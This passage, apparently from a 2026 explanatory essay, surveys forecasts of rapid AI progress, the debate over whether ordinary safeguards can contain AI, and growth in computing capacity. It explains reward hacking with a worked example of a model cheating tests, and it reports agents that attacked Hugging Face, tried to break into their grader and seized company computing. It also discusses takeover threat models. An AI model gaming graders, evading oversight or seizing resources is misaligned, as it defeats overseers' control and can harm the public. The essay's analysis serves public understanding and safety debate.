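The present uplift is hard to measure, however. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4, though they may well exaggerate. If we start from 1.2 and change nothing else, the answer becomes 33 months, or about May 2029. The date is therefore quite sensitive to the present uplift, which nobody knows well, but it still falls before 2030. A longer doubling time would change the date more.

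In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Even the most aggressive model used by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by then. They responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) with a much more alarming forecast, that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

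Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most of the resulting dates for the superhuman researcher fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't check the central number. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than such forecasts imply.

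The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the April update, and to November 2027 in August. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. To their credit, they publish such checks and change their minds in public. But a forecast that can shift by years because of one partly censored report doesn't deserve much confidence.

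### Why goals might go wrong at scale

A rapid increase in capability would be much less frightening if we could rely on AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Many researchers doubt that we can, because of how developers train them. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test, but it can reward only what it can observe.

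Suppose a model is being trained to write programs that pass a set of tests. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The model can also cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, which works 90% of the time if the grader doesn't notice. If the grader catches one cheat in five and gives it no points, cheating gets full marks 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. Training will therefore favour cheating, although nobody asked for it. For honest attempts to score higher on average, the grader would have to catch more than a third of the cheats.

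On harder tasks, an honest attempt might succeed only 30% of the time. If cheating works as well as before, the grader has to catch more than two thirds of the cheats for honest work to score better on average, and harder work is usually harder to check. This connects the claim about overseers to the claim about goals, because the score becomes a poorer guide to the quality of the work as models surpass the people who grade them. Heavier penalties for cheating would help, but they could also teach the model to cheat only where it won't be caught.

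Scores also don't show a model's motives. A model whose goal is honest work will behave the same as one whose goal is high marks whenever the grader can see everything. Their behavior may differ only when the grader can't see everything, and by then the model may be in use.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) compare AI training with evolution. Evolution gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar's energy helped our ancestors survive, but people ended up wanting the taste itself and invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to acquire similarly unexpected wants, and to satisfy them in ways that leave no room for us once it has the power.

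Running more copies doesn't average out these faults, because copies with the same weights share bad motives as well as mistakes. A dishonest employee in a firm of a million people is likely to have honest colleagues who might notice. Dwarkesh Patel concluded that if the AIs in his imagined workforce are misaligned (have goals that conflict with people's), then so are most of the world's minds. The faults could also persist in later models, because an AI that does AI research will help train and grade its successors.

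Shared weights also have an advantage. A developer who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them and can correct them together, which no employer can do with people. This helps with faults that testers can provoke, but not much with a fault that appears only when the model has a real chance of getting away with misbehaving.

The best objection to this view is that it assumes a kind of mind that does not exist. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticizes the "hidden assumption" that an AI must be fixated on one coherent, narrow goal. Real models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and are psychologically much messier. They seem to have many weak and partly conflicting motives, including some decent ones, so they may misbehave now and then without working steadily towards taking power.

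A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a conclusion people have argued for carefully, not a hidden assumption. The commenter wrote that a system could have very complicated motives and still behave like a "ruthless sociopath". One argument for this is that training on long and difficult tasks rewards persistence, so it may gradually remove hesitations that get in the way of a high score.

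Both sides can point to real models. Most conversations with today's models support Amodei's description, but in a later essay he describes the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as something close to a fanatical collective, which sacrificed its members for the group and tried to break into the program that graded it. The objection makes disaster look less inevitable but can't rule it out, because even in a system with many motives, one strong motive that conflicts with human control is enough to cause it.

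### How likely, how soon, and what to do

Those who take the argument seriously disagree widely about the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares, the most pessimistic, hold that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They give no date, so their claim doesn't depend on the forecasts for 2027. Chan and colleagues treat permanent loss of control as one of three main dangers of an intelligence explosion. The others are that new capabilities arrive faster than society can adapt, and that one company or state turns a small lead into overwhelming power.

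In November 2026, some people warned that AI could cause a catastrophe within a year. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Mowshowitz, who is himself very worried about AI, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought it an unlikely but realistic possibility that people would lose control that year. Mother Jones describes the shortest estimates as outliers and reports that even in this small community, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

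Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more limited prediction. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over the whole Internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe but not necessarily a loss of control, since people might regain control of the computers.

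The proposed remedies differ even more:

- Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on further progress towards superintelligence. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.
- Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but would also accept a substantial slowdown.
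- Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.
- Chan and colleagues want governments to see how much research AI is doing, by placing auditors in companies and requiring regular reports. Governments should also be able to limit the speed of progress, and should have emergency plans ready before an explosion begins.

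Much of this disagreement is about whether people can make a very capable system's goals safe in the time available. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger, and he has proposed legal speed limits to keep AI research from becoming fully automatic. But in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objected, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that careful management may be enough for today's systems but not for superintelligence.

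Amodei and Lifland's group also draw opposite conclusions from their fear of China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply, in effect, that rushing carries the same danger, because China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the finished model. If they are right about the theft, an American company that rushed would gain only a brief lead, and there would soon be two sets of dangerous machines to control.

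## The view that limits and ordinary safeguards will hold

Many people who study AI doubt that a sufficiently capable system will sooner or later get its way, an assumption behind the most alarming forecasts. They doubt it for largely unrelated reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to become far more capable but think people can keep control of what it can do in the world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, think the current kind of model will never become generally competent. The median expert on a large forecasting panel expects AI to become generally competent, but not until about 2050.

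### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the Internet are normal. They therefore expect it to bring great change, but over decades.

Their reason is that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it has much effect. *Invention* produces a method, such as the large language model, which learns to predict text and is the basis of today's chatbots and agents. *Innovation* turns the method into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits needed to make good use of it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models led to AI code editors, and individuals began making simple apps with them.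 In the last stage, people might each have software made just for them.

Each stage of developing and adopting a technology takes time that better methods can't remove. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took more than two decades because the cars couldn't be allowed to learn by crashing. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics.

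This view doesn't require AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They also gave little weight to self-improving AI, because many of the obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology itself.

### Capability and power

The argument about safety rests on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Power, as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on permissions, equipment and other people's cooperation as well as skill. An agent may be able to write a bank transfer, but it can't move money if the bank's computers reject its instructions.

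More capable AI systems could gain more power, which could lead to people losing control of them. People who fear superintelligence usually think very capable systems will inevitably gain power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to give AI goals that don't conflict with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power.

Narayanan and Kapoor would safeguard AI agents mostly with methods that engineers already use. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. The company can limit the agent to known suppliers and to payments below $5,000, a practice called least privilege. A separate, simpler program can stop all payments if the hourly total looks unusual, and the bank can hold each payment for a day so that somebody can reverse it. The agent can't raise these limits by getting better at accounting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve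 every action, since that would remove most of the benefit of automation and people would soon approve everything without looking.

Defences against criminals can also operate at several points. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether they are a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop the fraud, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

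Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will often adopt such controls in their own interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also note that social media companies neglected safety for years without much penalty, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. An AI company that ran a dangerous experiment might or might not be penalised, depending on whether outsiders could see what happened.

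They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. To make this testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is harder to test than it sounds. A chatbot that talked people into giving to charity wouldn't refute it, because people often give willingly.

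The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, rejects most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the pair's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control can work without alignment. The claim about control has an obvious weakness, because the spending limit in the invoice example is itself software, and an agent good enough at finding software faults might remove it. Unlike skill at accounting, skill at hacking gives an agent extra power. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. That is logically correct, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden change later.

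Others reach the same conclusion with less argument. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan put extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing, although he has argued that something like AGI may already exist. The comparison isn't very good, because AI agents have already broken into companies' computers.

### Concessions in 2026

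Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claims. In May 2026, they explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that slow adoption protects jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change its habits. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepted that AI would affect employment slowly but expected it to become dangerous quickly in many fields, and thought this might justify extraordinary government powers.

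Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, their term for making society better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones, so restricting private models would delay attackers only briefly. They cite fuzzers, programs that find faults in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have for years found faults far better than unaided people can, and anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not an AI helped to plan the attack.

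The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They had written in 2025 that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but OpenAI was still testing the agents involved and had not released them to customers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

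They still think that better control will help more than better alignment. They think OpenAI could have prevented the attack with known methods, but that more capable agents will need new ones. They now want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how these companies govern themselves.

They also found some support for their expectation that dangers grow gradually. The agents misbehaved while they were still bad at hiding it and far from capable of serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This interpretation is reasonable, but the record includes only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so it would look the same if other agents had hidden theirs well.

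The concession about precautions matters most, because safeguards protect no one unless they are switched on. The original view was partly a prediction that companies would control their agents because doing so was profitable. After 2026, it is closer to a recommendation that they should.

### Doubts about the models themselves

LeCun and Marcus raise a different possibility, that language models can't become generally competent. If they can't, extra computing will only produce better versions of a limited technology, and a forecast that depends on superhuman AI researchers will fail however many chips companies install.

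One of LeCun's arguments is that a language model's mistakes accumulate, as they do when a job passes through many agents. The model writes its answer in small pieces, and each piece depends on the ones before. If each piece has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the answer irreparably wrong, an answer of 5,000 pieces has less than a 1% chance of avoiding such an error, so models would almost always fail at long tasks.

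The mathematics is correct, but its assumptions don't fit agents well. An agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so it can fix many of its mistakes. If it fixes 99 of every 100, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000, and the 5,000-piece answer ends up correct about 95% of the time. LeCun's other main argument is harder to dismiss. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines will have to learn how the world works from sources such as video.

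Marcus has long argued that neural networks do poorly in situations unlike their training examples, and that they need to be combined with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In 2025 he claimed some vindication because models had improved by using tools such as code interpreters.

Neither LeCun nor Marcus has given up his central claim. LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The same month, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. Both accept that the systems are useful. It has become hard to maintain that these systems can only repeat familiar patterns. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, like-for-like scores from the ARC Prize Foundation rose from under 1% in March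 2026 to about 63% in September.

The remaining claim, that these systems lack the full range of human abilities, may well be true, but it is much less reassuring than a claim that they can't do difficult things. A system could be excellent at programming and hacking while having little idea how to clear a table. Marcus's preferred explanation of the progress, that models become much more capable once they can run ordinary programs, is no more reassuring. If that is right, the limits of a model on its own are a poor guide to what agents can do, because companies already give their agents such tools.

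### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

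The year 2050 is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century, and multiplying the two answers gives a rough unconditional forecast. Experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, which makes about 20% overall (0.8 × 0.25). The same calculation gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximations, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

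The panel's definition of AGI is also very demanding. The AI must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. An AI that surpassed every programmer and hacker but was a mediocre psychotherapist would not qualify, nor would one that could do everything at six times the human cost. The forecast is evidence that an AI able to replace office workers completely will not arrive soon, but a dangerous system could arrive before then.

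FRI also asked about software tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The table gives the median answers for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Group | Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had almost reached the experts' forecast for December more than seven months early. Reaching eight hours would take only about 1.4 more doublings. The experts' date of 2030 would be right only if each doubling took more than two and a half years.

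There have been other misses. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has reported that superforecasters in its 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved this in July 2025. FRI's 2026 paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

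People who underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks may still be right about the economy, since passing an exam is easier than doing a job. But the panel has little confidence that AI will resemble ordinary technologies. When asked how important AI would be by 2040, experts gave on average a 35% chance that it would be as important as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be more important, comparable to agriculture or even the rise of humans.

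### Adoption and revenue

The available figures on adoption mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of firms using AI, as measured by one US Census question, rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach half of all firms in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion instead, it will reach half in less than three. Either would be quick compared with electrification, although a firm may count as a user long before it reorganises any of its work.

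Effects on profit have been slower to appear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Presumably people still had to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it.

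AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from more than $20 billion in 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion by the end of September. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

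AI companies' sales can rise rapidly while AI use spreads slowly, if each customer spends more. If a company's sales doubled while the number of firms using AI rose by the 22% shown in the Census figures, spending per firm would have risen by about 64%. The real calculation is messier because many customers are individuals or are outside the United States. Rapidly rising sales do suggest that some customers are finding a great deal to do with AI. Even on the highest figures, though, the two companies' combined revenue is only about a thousandth of the world economy. Over the next few years, that revenue may matter mainly because it helps pay for more computing.

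### Inside a laboratory and outside it

An AI company can run a new model on its own machines the day training ends, without waiting for a finished product, a customer or a change in the law. Agents could take over almost all of its research while most American firms still used no AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which progress depends on repeated contact with real users.

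The disagreement is partly about where AI can get its experience. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss the idea that the outside world slows AI down because agents must fail at real tasks before they can learn from the failures, and few people want to be the test subjects. This argument works well for an agent that books holidays, but much less well for programming or breaking into practice computers, because a laboratory can create millions of exercises and check the answers automatically. Those skills would also speed up AI research and help agents escape supervision, so the need for real-world experience may be a weaker limit on the abilities that worry people most.

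An extraordinary ability in a laboratory does not automatically give an AI power elsewhere. An agent that designs a new drug still has to wait for trials on patients, and it can't run an electricity company unless the company lets it. How much power an AI might gain from its abilities depends partly on whose cooperation it needs. It needs a hospital's consent to take over the hospital's work but not to break into its computers, so hacking is the clearest exception to the rule that people decide how much power AI has.

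Agents that took over a laboratory would also start with its valuable computing infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken control of a large part of the company's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents did not, however, treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in two if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and somewhat lower if they took more care.

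Getting from stolen computers to lasting control of a country would take many more steps. Agents would need money that banks could freeze, equipment that somebody has to deliver, and helpers who might report them. Christiano thinks AI could have advantages in hacking, persuasion and new weapons, which would make these steps easier. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be no better than well-equipped humans at persuasion, the agents will find it much harder to replace people who stop cooperating.

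Slow adoption also weakens defence. Hospitals and small government agencies that take years to adopt useful AI will probably take years to adopt protection against hostile AI too. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that many such organisations are badly defended, and that resilience requires action from a great many of them and from the federal government, which tends to act slowly.

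## Whether computing capacity will keep growing exponentially

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so the growth rates in this debate are estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. The estimates are good enough to show that computing capacity has grown very fast, but a recent slowdown would be harder to detect because it would probably be smaller than the margins of error at first.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

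Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the world's total computing capacity starting from chip makers' sales. It combines the companies' financial results and public statements with prices, media reports and analysts' estimates. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2024 at roughly $25,000 each, for a total of $13.8 billion. Nvidia discloses enough to make such estimates fairly reliable, but there is much less evidence on Amazon's Trainium chips. For most chips, the true number could differ from the best estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

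Researchers can estimate how much computing a company uses from its electricity use. In an example from Epoch AI, a company adds 100 megawatts in a year when H100s account for 60% of the power that Nvidia's new chips need and older A100s account for 40%. The example assumes that an H100 needs 1,500 watts and an A100 needs 1,000, so the company has probably added about 40,000 of each. An A100 has a little less than a third of an H100's speed, so together the chips are equivalent to about 53,000 H100s.

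Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much computing and power individual sites have and when new buildings will open. By September 2026 it had covered 86 sites, which together had about 44% of the world's AI computing.

The world totals include chips that are ready to install, some of which wait months before anyone switches them on. The totals also don't subtract retired chips, but this matters little for now because chips from the last two years make up most of the stock.

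### Growth up to late 2026

The computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, because Nvidia's H100 reached the market in large numbers just after the release of ChatGPT.

Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of computing capacity tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. An earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year, which many people still repeat, is an average since 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported 2.6-fold growth for the year to the second quarter of 2026.

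A fall from 3 to 2.6 doesn't by itself mean that sales are slowing. The stock's growth over a year depends on how large the year's additions are compared with what already exists:

growth of stock = 1 + (additions ÷ stock at the start)

In 2025, additions of 13.3 million H100-equivalents tripled the stock of computing capacity from 6.7 million to 20 million. If additions grow 2.5-fold to about 33 million in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, or about 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

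There are weak signs of a real slowdown, though. Epoch AI's rounded totals put sales up to the middle of 2025 at about 12 million H100-equivalents, and 2.6-fold growth would bring that to about 31 million a year later. Chip makers would then have added about 11 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 5 million in the first half of 2025. That is roughly a doubling rather than 2.5-fold growth, but rounding alone could explain the difference. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of slowing, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowing might only be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

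Computing capacity was also growing roughly this fast before the present boom. The combined computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster still. An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of what it has done, and the chips have to keep this record in memory, so memory and the links between chips matter as well as raw speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Epoch AI index that estimates how many requests with such long records a chip can serve at once. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The index counts one Nvidia GB300 chip as equal to eight of the company's older H200s.

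Part of this jump probably won't recur. On the index, the next Nvidia platform has only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. The index is also theoretical, and in a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed. The number of agents that companies can run has recently grown faster than the usual figures suggest, but it would be a mistake to extend the 4.6-fold rate to 2030.

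### Three projections to the end of 2028

The projections below, in millions of H100-equivalents, start from 20 million at the end of 2025, of which about 13 million were new that year.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions stay at the 2025 level | 33 | 47 | 60 |
| Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 53 | 137 | 345 |
| The stock triples every year | 60 | 180 | 540 |

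In the top row, chip factories keep running but nobody expands them. The stock still triples, but it takes three years, until the end of 2028. This projection already looks much too low, since the stock had probably reached about 31 million by the middle of 2026.

The other two rows differ because tripling the stock every year requires additions to triple too. Chip makers would have to add 360 million H100-equivalents in 2028, compared with 208 million if additions grow 2.5-fold a year. Tripling would continue the growth rate of 2025, when the stock was still small, but the latest figures don't support that rate.

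A slowdown could also be milder, with companies no longer raising their spending but chips still improving. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement in computing per dollar at about 30% a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 49% a year since 2023. If additions reach 33 million in 2026 and spending then stays flat, the stock would still grow at these rates of improvement to roughly 150 to 180 million by the end of 2028, about eight times its size at the end of 2025.

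*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper feature by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives about 200 million for the same date, although it uses Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time. Its figure is lower mainly because it treats the 20 million of December 2025 as the total for mid-2026, which leaves room for tenfold growth over about two and a half years instead of sixteenfold growth over three. The nine-month doubling time also describes the capacity added, not total capacity, though it is a reasonable approximation for the total.

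### The largest sites

A developer that wants to train one very large model depends more on its biggest data centres than on the world's total computing capacity. Epoch AI has tracked the record capacity for a single site since August 2024 and used companies' plans to project future records. The table shows some of the records.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
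| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (planned) | QTS, Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The record has doubled about every seven months so far. The plans imply slower growth. From July 2026 to January 2028 is 18 months, and the record would grow by a factor of 3.7 ÷ 1.1, or about 3.4:

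doubling time = 18 ÷ log₂(3.4) ≈ 10 months

If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Growth would also be very uneven, because the table shows no new record for 15 months after Colossus 2 and then three in about three months.

Epoch AI made these projections in June 2026. In November, it described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre, so Colossus 2 did take the lead, but this doesn't show that it reached 1.1 million on time. The projections for early 2028 could be too low, because companies may not yet have announced everything that will open by then, or too high, because large buildings often open late.

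In its 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the size of the Grok 4 run. At 8-bit precision, with chips running at 40% of their top speed, 3.7 million H100-equivalents would need more than two years to complete it. If the record kept doubling every ten months after January 2028, the largest site would have nearly 20 million H100-equivalents two years later and could finish the run in about five months. A run of this size therefore still looks achievable by the end of the decade, but with little time to spare unless a company links several sites.

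### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Manufacturers join these parts in a process called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging, not the supply of processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that by May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

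High prices should encourage memory makers to add factories, but these take years to build. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that hardware makers had invested far too little to keep up with demand. There weren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction, and the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by about 30% since November.

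Later in the decade, the main limit may be the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expected ASML to be the biggest constraint on AI computing by 2030. According to Longport, Patel said ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year, may reach 80 in the next few years, and would find it hard to exceed 100 by the end of the decade. He also calculated that a one-gigawatt data centre full of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 silicon wafers made with one of the most advanced processes.

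Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Patel's work to estimate how much AI computing these machines could support. It assumes that chip factories will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce enough chips between 2026 and 2031 for 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI data centres. Adding 80 to 100 machines a year would expand a fleet of that size by only about 15% a year. Chip makers can increase AI computing faster than that for a while by improving their designs and shifting production from phones and other products to AI, but AI's share of production can't rise indefinitely.

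Europe 2031 therefore forecasts a gradual slowdown. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in electrical power, will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031, while yearly growth falls from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. These figures understate growth in computing, because the amount of computing per watt is also rising. The doubling times for the largest sites, seven months for computing and ten for power, imply that it rises about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued, computing capacity would still grow nearly 1.8-fold in 2031. The forecast depends on assumptions about factories that don't exist yet, but it is a plausible account of how growth could slow without stopping.

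### Electricity and the grid

The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, or 1,500 watts each. Epoch AI compares AI's power use in mid-2026, in the tens of gigawatts, with that of New York State. If computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, the middle projection of 345 million would need roughly 180 to 190 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That would add about 150 gigawatts in three years, the output of 150 very large power plants.

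Epoch AI notes that the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. A data centre that relies on the public grid must also wait for a connection. Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity on site, and Patel argued that power would not stop growth in the United States. The shortage of chips supports his view for now, because developers are bidding up the rent on four-year-old chips, which they would not do if they had no electricity.

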